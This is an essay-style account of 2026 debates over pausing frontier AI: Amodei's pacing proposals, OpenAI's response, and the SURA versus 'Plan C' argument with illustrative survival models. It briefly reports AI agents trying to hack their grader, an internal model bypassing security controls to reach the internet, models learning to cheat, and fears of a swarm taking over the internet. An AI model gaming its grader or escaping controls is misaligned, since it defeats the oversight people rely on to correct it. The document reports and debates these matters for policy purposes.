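*Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon left the industry altogether two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested. This makes it hard to argue that he left for money. Dario Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

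### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he feared that its progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it.

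His other reason was the OpenAI incident, in which the agents had sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack into the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought it was a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure, since milder versions had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

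Amodei still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026, models misbehaved in ways that researchers could examine, and he believed spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

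This is close to Bostrom's advice to move quickly at first and pause late, but it deals only with alignment research. Governments could have spent the previous three years learning how to verify a slowdown, and they did not need capable models to start. The employees who signed the July letter said that the world still lacked the tools for verification.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

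- Embedded evaluators. Each leading company would give outsiders such as METR the same kind of access as its employees. They would check its safety practices and training methods and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
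- Global coordination. The United States and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

The rest of the plan depends on the evaluators, because no company can rely on a rival's promise to slow down unless somebody checks. But evaluators could also increase the danger if they reveal how close the competitors are. In the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, teams that know this usually take more risks. Evaluators would therefore do better to tell competitors about a company's safety practices than about its latest capabilities.

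Under Amodei's plan, companies would continue to train more capable models, which a pause would prevent. They would spend longer aligning and safeguarding each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. Amodei expected that progress would "still seem fast".

Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, according to Manton Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella supported the idea within hours, Parekh writes, while Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, opposed it.

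### From an essay to a draft law

Amodei published a sequel on 30 November, when he also announced the delay to Anthropic's next model. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He now wanted Congress to pass a law for companies at or near the frontier, with five elements that Parekh lists:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
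- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models and could block internal training as well as release.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models that reached certain capability thresholds could not go further in training or deployment without matching gains in safety and security.

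He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they had followed the rules.

Anthropic has also taken some steps without waiting for a law. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company won't release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It has repaired over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, many of which its models found. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable, although safety and security researchers may use it. Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent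 commitments.

He wants the legal waiting period to start at 60 to 90 days. Its effect depends on how long it takes to build each generation of models:

generations per year = 365 / (days to build + days of waiting)

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

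The building times are hypothetical. If each generation takes four months to build, a 14-day wait would slow progress by only about a tenth. If AI could build its successor in a week, the same wait would cut the number of generations in a given period by two-thirds, and a 90-day wait would cut it by more than nine-tenths. The rule would therefore slow progress most during the kind of sudden acceleration Amodei fears.

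These figures are a best case, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. A company might also train a series of slightly better models, none of which counted as "significantly" more capable than the last. The agency in charge would need to compare each model with the one researchers were using several months earlier.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security controls and gained access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

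A few hours after Amodei's sequel appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. In a separate statement, reported in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman said the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow".

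They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. Its advantage is that it is a single number that different companies could report. But two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in what they can do once their developers have trained them to use tools and carry out long tasks.

The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is fair if OpenAI itself decides when it is confident enough to raise the limits. The proposal could be a strict rule if an outside body decided instead and demanded strong evidence.

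### How close this comes to a pause

Like the rule PauseAI has wanted since 2023, Amodei's capability thresholds would require developers to show that a system is safe enough before going further. PauseAI would apply its rule by treaty and expects it to stop the most powerful training runs now, because nobody can yet supply the evidence. Amodei wants to begin with an American law and expects careful companies to satisfy it. His thresholds could amount to a pause or hardly slow anybody down, depending on how strict the standard of proof is.

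Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on the day of its share sale, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon spoke at the protest. Amodei agreed that it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its successors without human involvement. But he argued that using AI to improve AI ranges from writing code for filtering data, which companies have used models to do for years, to full self-improvement. He wants the line for the waiting period to fall somewhere between the two. An outright ban would also need a line, and the protesters would presumably draw it much closer to the harmless end.

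Olle Häggström, the mathematician who had found the case for acceleration abhorrent, had responded to Amodei's September essay by comparing the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50 when the driver needed to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he wrote that 85 would have been more accurate than 50. The table above gives a similar answer. If a generation takes 120 days, a 14-day wait slows the car from 90 to about 81, and a 90-day wait slows it to about 51.

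Häggström also estimated the total delay. If AI needs six more generations to get beyond Anthropic's control, six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while the waiting period in Amodei's proposed law would add between 360 and 540. The longer delay is roughly the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September, so the law comes much closer to his goal than Anthropic's experiment does. Häggström thinks Anthropic should adopt the longer wait, or preferably stop, whatever its competitors do.

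In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz supports the proposals on state laws and liability but objects to the reasoning behind the plan. Amodei writes that AI risk is not a matter of chance and that the right choices can make it very small, but Mowshowitz thinks he asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers this weak evidence that they would control a superintelligence. Anthropic also hopes rivals will copy its safety practices, but Mowshowitz considers even those badly inadequate.

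### Should the companies set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but doesn't want AI companies to design their own regulation. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's share sale, and argues that each of his proposals would benefit Anthropic. For instance, requiring every company to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs would cost Anthropic's competitors more than it would cost Anthropic.

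Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf also saw Anthropic advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company's staff will eventually apply for jobs there, and that if they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He expects the relationship to resemble that between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accountants who failed to expose its fraud.

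Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because even the September essay asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. The November proposal goes further, with licensed testers who could block a training run. But Karpf's question about pay still stands, and it also applies to the licensed testers if companies choose and pay them. If a government agency funded evaluation with a levy on AI companies, that would remove the most obvious conflict of interest.

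### The Trump administration attacks effective altruism

President Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. According to Forlini, his administration feared that regulation would help China and that slower AI development could bring down the stock market. Several of his officials attacked effective altruism instead of answering Amodei's proposals. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, called its ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

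Effective altruists were a convenient target. In a 2024 survey of the movement, about 70% of respondents leaned left, three-quarters were white, most were highly educated men, and the average age was 32. None of this is evidence about whether AI is dangerous. In a Politico poll from the same period, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and the great majority of them can't have been effective altruists.

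The administration's actions were less hostile than its posts. It set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei wrote in his sequel that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

### Claims of a coordinated campaign

On 29 October the *Stanford Review*, a student publication, accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. Wang (2026) argues in *INVESTIGATION* that they used a network of charities, campaign groups and political committees to exploit the OpenAI incident, the staff letter and Coxon's resignation.

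His evidence is mostly about employment and financial ties. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's two leaders, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, gave money to a political committee that gets most of its funds from Anthropic through another group. Two members of Congress introduced AI bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Anthropic is among the largest sources of donations to both members.

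Wang shows that people with EA connections helped to organise the letter, which readers may reasonably want to know. But people who have worked on the same problem for ten years have usually shared employers and funders, whether or not they are carrying out a plan. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. Adler seems unlikely to be an agent of Anthropic, since he had told Nolan that many researchers considered it the company most likely to get everyone killed. Wang also gives the number of signatories as 1,300 and describes the letter as a call to slow AI development, although the signatories asked only for the tools to do so.

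Two weeks earlier, Scott Alexander had answered a different accusation in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Some commentators thought that AI companies talked about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to persuade governments to ban smaller competitors. Alexander replied that independent experts were just as worried. Besides the survey of AI researchers, he cited Hinton and Bengio, who have no major AI company to promote, and former employees who gave up large sums to speak freely. (Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried.)

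He also showed that the companies' leaders had held these fears for years. Amodei discussed superintelligence at length with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before he worked in the industry. Two years earlier, he had told GiveWell's readers that he worried mainly about asteroids and nuclear war. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he hired Hedley to advise on policy. Hedley suggested that OpenAI might avoid an arms race by forming a coalition of AI companies, which would eventually work with an international body. According to Hedley, Brockman kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

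Hedley's career fits Alexander's account better than Wang's. In Alexander's account, the same few people have been proposing coordination since long before there was much money in it, while Wang treats Hedley's career as a sign of a recent campaign.

Alexander refutes the claim that the fear was invented, but he doesn't answer Karpf, who thinks sincere people can still favour rules that suit their company. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay for extra safety work. The rise could have had many causes, but investors at least didn't treat the delay as a serious loss.

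### The November warnings

In the days before Anthropic's share sale, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

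Axios relied largely on insiders' accounts, and outsiders can't examine models that the companies haven't released. But holding back a model doesn't remove the danger if the model can break out of a test, as events that summer had shown. Anthropic replied similarly that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Paul Christiano, an outside researcher, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). His earlier 50% estimate of doom had no date. He worried that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to cheat. In a similar case that summer, OpenAI's agents tried to hack their grader. Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event as Christiano that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how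 to control it.

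## November 2026: whether safety-minded companies should stop alone

Amodei and Altman wanted limits that would bind every company. Without such limits, a company that fears what it is building has to decide for itself whether to continue. In *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), posted on LessWrong on 31 October, Scott Alexander argued against the view that such a company should stop, which he believed most rationalists and effective altruists had come to hold. He called this view SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness".

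As Alexander describes SURA, a company that takes alignment seriously must stop, even if it expects its rivals to race on without it. On this view, its worried employees should quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than the others. A country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects another country, such as China, to continue. By his definition, people who hold this view have no plan for what happens if the race goes on anyway.

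### Plan A and Plan C

Alexander sorts strategies into two groups, using names from the AI Futures Project, which distinguishes several more. Plan A is a global pause on AI development, which he hopes would last for decades. Researchers could use the time to work on alignment or on making people more intelligent, or governments could strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely.

Plan C is for a world where nobody gets a global pause in time. The companies that take alignment seriously try to stay well ahead of those that don't. When AI is on the brink of superintelligence, they pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts and use that time for alignment research. Then they release what they hope is an aligned superintelligence, just before the nearest careless company can build its own. Alexander calls this "burning the lead", so a company six months ahead could pause for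 six months.

He wants them to wait until the last moment because, as Bostrom argued, alignment research should go best with very advanced AI to study. Alexander admits the plan is dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race can't be stopped.

Plan A needs public awareness, politicians who understand the danger, and technology to check that nobody is cheating on a treaty. Plan C needs companies that take alignment seriously, a long lead, good alignment teams, and some assurance that the companies will slow down and use up their lead when the time comes. A careful company that stops now loses its lead, and if its alignment researchers also resign, it couldn't make much use of a lead even if it had one.

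Alexander says that until about 2023, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was very unlikely and prepared for Plan C. After ChatGPT alarmed the public, they put more effort into Plan A, and he thinks they were right to. But he complains that newcomers either haven't heard of Plan C or think it's an accelerationist trick, while older members scorn it. He worries most about proposals that would ruin Plan C for a tiny increase in the chance of Plan A, or none.

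### When stopping alone would help

Some invented figures show how much depends on the prospects of Plan C. Let p be the chance of a global pause, A the chance that humanity survives if there is one, and C the chance that it survives under Plan C. Then

survival = p × A + (1 − p) × C

Suppose that A is 90% and p is 10%, and that a careful company's decision to stop alone would raise p to 15% but cut C by a tenth. If C starts at 50%, it falls to 45%, and the overall chance of survival changes as follows:

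before: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.54

after: 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.45 = 0.52

If C starts at only 10%, the same decision raises the chance of survival from 18% to about 21%. The decision breaks even when C is one third. Below that, the race is so likely to end badly that the better chance of a pause outweighs the damage to Plan C.

| Effect of stopping alone | Survival if C starts at 50% | Survival if C starts at 10% |
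|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops alone | 54.0% | 18.0% |
| p rises to 15%, C falls by a tenth | 51.8% | 21.2% |
| p stays at 10%, C falls by a tenth | 49.5% | 17.1% |
| p rises to 15%, C stays the same | 56.0% | 22.0% |

Two people can therefore agree on the chance of a pause, and on how much stopping alone would raise it, and still disagree about whether to stop. MIRI's staff think almost nobody would survive a race to superintelligence, so for them C is close to zero and there is hardly anything to lose by stopping. Amodei seems to accept this reasoning in that extreme case. He wrote in November that he believed AI could be built safely, but "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project's response to his essay, quotes this passage, which includes no exception for a rival that keeps going.

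Alexander's strongest claim is about p. If stopping alone doesn't make a pause more likely, as in the third row of figures, it does harm whatever the value of C. He thinks stopping alone could even make a pause less likely.

### Small changes, and one person's resignation

Zvi Mowshowitz replied two days later in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should presumably stop unless they have a very good reason to carry on. But he found less to disagree about in practice than the two essays' titles suggest. Both men support a global pause, and Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's best point is that a pause probably won't happen, so much of humanity's hope rests on Plan C. That matches the model, in which Plan C supplies 45 of the 54 percentage points of survival when C is 50%, and half of the total even when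 C is 10%.

Mowshowitz disagrees about the effect of doing a little more of what SURA recommends. Plan C would suffer if every careful company closed and every worried employee left, but the choice is not between that and doing nothing. He thinks awareness and political support help both plans, though not equally. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to do Plan C slightly more good than harm, but is unsure. He also points out that a community may need people working on both plans without each person or group having to do both, and he disputes that rationalists and effective altruists have agreed to work on Plan A alone.

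The model can be applied to small changes as well. If an action raises p by a small amount and lowers C by a small amount, then

change in survival ≈ (rise in p) × (A − C) − (fall in C) × (1 − p)

With C at 50%, the action has to raise p by more than 2.25 times as much as it lowers C. With C at 10%, it has to raise p by only slightly more than it lowers C. An alignment researcher who leaves quietly probably lowers C without raising p. Someone who worked on making models more capable and leaves loudly may raise p without lowering C. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that way in September and made headlines as far away as Singapore (in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), for example). Mowshowitz thinks it obvious that leaving while raising the alarm works. It worked for Coxon, but the hundredth researcher to resign will get much less attention.

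The formula also treats p as independent of the race, although Plan C may affect it. A careful company that tries to stay ahead speeds up the whole field, which leaves governments less time to negotiate. If this halved the chance of a pause, from 10% to 5%, the chance of survival would fall from 54% to 52% with C at 50%, about as much as stopping alone lowers it in the first example. Alexander recognises that some people support SURA because racing uses up valuable time, and any defence of Plan C has to take that lost time into account.

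### Stopping for a while to see who follows

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving objected that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of the idea and had admitted this far into his essay. In Irving's version, a leading company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If no other company or country pauses in response, it resumes training.

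The company could define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. It would also offer to work with other companies and governments on a stricter definition later. The pause would harm Plan C less than SURA would, because the alignment team would stay together and even grow, and the company would still have products to sell.

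Irving thinks a conditional promise ("we will stop if you do") is not easier for a company to make than a decision to stop, though many people assume it is because it seems to require nothing until somebody else moves. To keep the promise, executives would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals had really stopped, or would stop if asked. Companies don't usually act on such evidence, and they are better at carrying out a decision that depends only on themselves.

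Anthropic's experience with its scaling policy supports him, since the company dropped its promise to pause after its tests gave ambiguous results. Plan C has the same weakness, probably to a greater degree. To use up their lead at the right time, companies would have to agree on how close they were to superintelligence and how far behind the others were, with very high stakes and very little time to argue.

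The AI Futures Project wants the United States to do something similar as a country. Lifland writes that it should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that it is serious. Under his plan, American negotiators would then try very hard to get an international agreement. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, the Americans would resume, as slowly as they could without losing, while also trying to slow China down. This answers Alexander's complaint that people who want to stop first have no plan for a race that continues. It also means that the group whose plans Alexander borrowed wants something quite close to the third demand he criticises.

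In November, Anthropic showed much milder restraint than Irving had in mind, postponing only one training run and continuing its research. Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day waiting period while AI took over more of its research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei wants in law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges. If they are roughly right, Anthropic has given up little of its lead and gained the world little extra time.

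### Whether there will be a lead to burn

Plan C is worth much less if the careful companies are only slightly ahead. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (29 November 2026), by the LessWrong user CA23, argues that this is likely. CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and would then pause and use up its lead working on alignment. After that, it would let AI improve itself the rest of the way and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single action that changes the world enough to remove the danger. CA23 considers this strategy deeply flawed and expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when the time comes.

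CA23 also lists several points in favour of Anthropic's strategy. Lasting safety is very hard to achieve, and few people have described a complete plan for it. If the risk of misalignment turned out to be negligible, the strategy might be the best available. Anthropic's models misbehave less than OpenAI's in ordinary use, and the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Its commercial success also gives it influence over policy. Most of these are reasons to be glad that Anthropic exists, and they would still apply if it had no lead, but they don't show that it could carry out the last part of the plan.

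The length of the lead makes a large difference to what a company gives up by stopping. Suppose that a careful company with no lead would have a 20% chance of getting superintelligence right, and that each month of alignment research at the brink removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Suppose too that the chance of a global pause is 10%, as before, and that a company which stops alone loses its whole lead. The last column shows how high its decision would have to raise the chance of a pause to make up for the loss:

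| Lead | C with that lead | Chance of a pause needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 57% | 58% |
| 2 months | 35% | 30% |
| 1 month | 28% | 20% |
| 2 weeks | 24% | 15% |

On these figures, someone who expects a six-month lead should therefore find Alexander's argument convincing, because no single company's decision is likely to make a global pause more probable than not. Someone who agrees with CA23 about the lead needs only a modest effect on politics to justify stopping. Even Irving's trial pause has a noticeable downside when the lead is long. If a company used one month of a six-month lead to wait for others to follow, and the month achieved nothing else, the chance of a global pause would have to rise from 10% to about 21% to justify the wait.

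The result also depends on how much a month of research achieves. Lifland doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing with confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the work, and expects it to take many years of slower progress. He says America's lead over China is far shorter than that. If each month removed a fiftieth of the remaining risk, a six-month lead would raise C from 20% to only 29%. A company could then justify giving up the whole lead if doing so raised the chance of a pause to 22%.

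The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agreed with Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). He thinks safety takes money and time, because companies have to monitor their models during training and delay them when something looks risky. Only a company with a lead and some market power can spare both. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up, and every company would have to take more risks to compete. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, partly because an AI would need robots that nobody has built before it could outlive humanity. He therefore thinks a pause in 2026 would waste the lead, and that people would later find it as silly as OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse.

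The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are his own. His point about the downsides of caution is sound and doesn't depend on his forecast. The forecast is much more doubtful, and almost the opposite of Paul Christiano's warning at the Hinton Lectures that month. The point about robots doesn't apply to an AI that people are using to do harm, or to one that is mistaken about what it needs.

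In October, Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, accused Anthropic of acting like any other company in the race, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. Calvin pointed to $500 billion of deals for computing power, a team designing the company's own chips, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a remark by the company that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the deals, the chips and the research spending were ordinary business. He listed major sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as supporting California's AI law, filtering requests about biology very strictly and delaying a powerful model called Mythos. He defended staying at the frontier by saying he had learned repeatedly that a company influences its rivals far more from there.

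That is a good argument for being at the frontier, but it differs from Alexander's. A company that leads in order to set an example never has a reason to give up its lead, because it would lose its influence too. The nearest thing to a written promise to do so is the delay that Anthropic's scaling policy can require when the company has a clear lead, but that requirement will never apply if CA23 is right about the lead.

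### If every side thinks it is the careful one

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has counted Alexander among his heroes since he was a teenager. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), published on 28 November, he quoted Alexander's old essays to argue against Plan C. In one of them, Alexander had argued that the right side wins only by luck if everyone uses "symmetric" weapons such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad people. He called logical argument "asymmetric" because it works better for people who are right.

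Buterin thinks Plan C is a symmetric weapon, meaning that anyone can use its argument, whatever their aims. The argument is that powerful AI is dangerous, that we are the good people, and that we must therefore build it first. A Chinese company that distrusts American ones could say the same, as could an American nationalist with no interest in alignment. Buterin compared Alexander's essay with a crude message from a technology entrepreneur who wanted to dominate the rest of the world, and concluded that the two plans are the same in practice. He judges actions by what would happen if everyone acted that way, and if everyone adopted Plan C, they would all race. He blames a change of outlook in AI circles around San Francisco, whose members used to look for the largest possible coalition and now look for a small one that can win. He gave all of these views only medium confidence.

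He goes slightly too far in treating the two plans as the same, since only one ends with the winner stopping to make its AI safe. But a rival can see only that the company is hurrying, not how its plan ends, and has to decide whether to hurry too. The race model by Armstrong and his co-authors raises the same worry, because hostility makes every team less careful.

Alexander replied on X, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of his answer. He said he favoured bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice was a pause agreed by all companies and governments, and his second was a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. He accepted that those companies might fail to agree, but said he had never thought that people should then press for surrender by whichever side they consider better.

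This answers the charge that he wants to dominate anybody, but it doesn't solve the problem of timing. Under Plan C, careful companies have to build up their lead before anyone knows whether bargaining will succeed, and building that lead makes bargaining more likely to fail. Outside evaluators could reduce the problem a little. They are about as close to an asymmetric weapon as a company in a race can get, because a company that let them confirm how much of its work went into safety would give rivals evidence that a careless company couldn't supply.

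### Which analogy fits

Alexander offered several comparisons in the same reply and admitted that none was perfect. He thinks both American parties are full of liars but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil, and he sees no sense in asking decent people to stop voting for them or asking their candidates to drop out mid-campaign. He thinks war is evil but would not ask good people to desert from the Ukrainian army. He would like all countries to give up nuclear weapons together but would not want one country to do so alone. He hates Twitter but stays on it because bad people would dominate the discussion if good people left.

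In the first two cases, victory for the better side is a good result. Nobody expects Ukraine to destroy the world by winning, but a careful AI company might. The comparison with nuclear weapons is closer because they too could kill everyone, but a country can keep them for decades without using them, whereas Plan C ends with the company releasing its superintelligence.

Ben Pace, a regular writer on LessWrong, answered on 3 December with comparisons of his own. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. In another, a country is building enough nuclear weapons to threaten everyone with extinction, and another country does the same to seize power first. He also imagines a social network so addictive that its users are dying, and a competitor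 that is just as deadly but plans to become safe once everybody has joined. Each time, Pace asks whether to reward the second group or condemn it along with the first.

His examples are better than Alexander's in one respect, because the supposedly good side creates the same danger as the bad one. But in the militia and nuclear weapons examples, he puts the reader in charge of a government that has already stopped the worse side. Such a government should stop the other side too, which is Plan A. Alexander's argument is about what to do when nobody can stop either side, and the examples give much less guidance in that situation.

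Pace's last case doesn't have this fault. Someone works at a company devoted to AI safety while another company builds a doomsday device. Then the safety company decides to build one too, because its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. Pace asks whether the employee should stay, or leave and condemn both companies. The answer depends a good deal on the assumption that the difference in safety is slight. Someone who thinks the careful company is ten times less likely to kill everyone can reasonably stay, and most supporters of Plan C think the difference is large.

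### Outcomes other than survival

The survival model counts only whether humanity lives through the arrival of superintelligence. The LessWrong user wolajacy objects to this in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026), arguing that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Wolajacy fears that a pause would become permanent by accident. AI progress depends on falling hardware costs and growing investment, and investment depends on market sentiment. If a pause broke the momentum, investors would leave and might not come back for a long time.

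The model can include this by counting a permanent pause as a failure. If half of all global pauses became permanent, and a world without superintelligence were worth nothing, A would fall from 90% to 45%. With C at 50%, a pause would then be worse than a race, so anything that made a pause more likely would make things worse. With C at 10%, a pause would still be much better. But almost nobody would value a world without superintelligence at nothing, since people live in one now.

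Katja Grace finds the fear of a permanent pause hard to understand. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she compares it to refusing to let anyone put out a fire on one's clothes for fear of never getting warm again. She thinks later generations are unlikely to forget the technology if it is as good as its supporters think, and that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding stopping too much.

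Decker has a better reason to fear that a pause would become permanent. He argues that nobody will ever be certain that alignment is solved, because an AI might always be hiding its aims, and so might the AIs that monitor it. A pause that lasts until someone has proof would therefore never end. This is a good argument against demanding proof, but a weaker one against a pause that ends when the evidence is strong. Decker himself thinks people manage to live with that sort of uncertainty, as they do in conversation, where neither person can prove that the other has understood.

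### Duties that the model leaves out

Even if everyone agreed on p, A and C, and the figures favoured staying in the race, some people would still say that a company has no right to do so. In everyday morality, it is wrong to expose a stranger to a serious risk of death without asking, and it is hardly an excuse that someone worse would have done the same. Superintelligence would expose about eight billion people to such a risk, and almost none of them have agreed to it. The model cannot represent this objection because it treats a death caused by a careful company the same as a death the company failed to prevent.

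Alexander lists this view among the beliefs that could make sense of SURA. Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist (someone who believes certain acts are wrong whatever good they do), but that building something that might kill everyone does look wrong in that way.

An absolute rule against putting others at risk would be too strict, since anyone who drives a car puts strangers at some risk. People who appeal to a duty have to say how large a risk is too large, and whether imposing one can ever be excused because it reduces a bigger risk from somebody else. A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation when the disease is worse, but normally needs the patient's consent. Plan C has no comparable step for getting consent, although a vote in a legislature would be a start.

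Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (Soares, 2026) on the day of the company's share sale. He writes that he has no confident answer to whether being able to build superintelligence more safely than the competition makes it moral to do so. He is confident, however, that anyone who takes on the job also takes on a greater responsibility, to do everything possible to "change the circumstances" that supposedly make it necessary.

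He thinks Amodei fails that test. In September the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei turned to Coxon's resignation and claimed that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost at once. Amodei's closest answer to the question was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Soares argues that someone who wanted governments to end the race would have used such an interview to explain why they should.

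Soares's standard is useful because one can apply it without settling the value of C. Under it, people who stay in the race should also do something that helps Plan A and reduces their company's lead little or not at all. Amodei has met part of the standard by asking Congress for a speed limit, but he has also continued to describe a pause as undesirable, which makes one harder to get.

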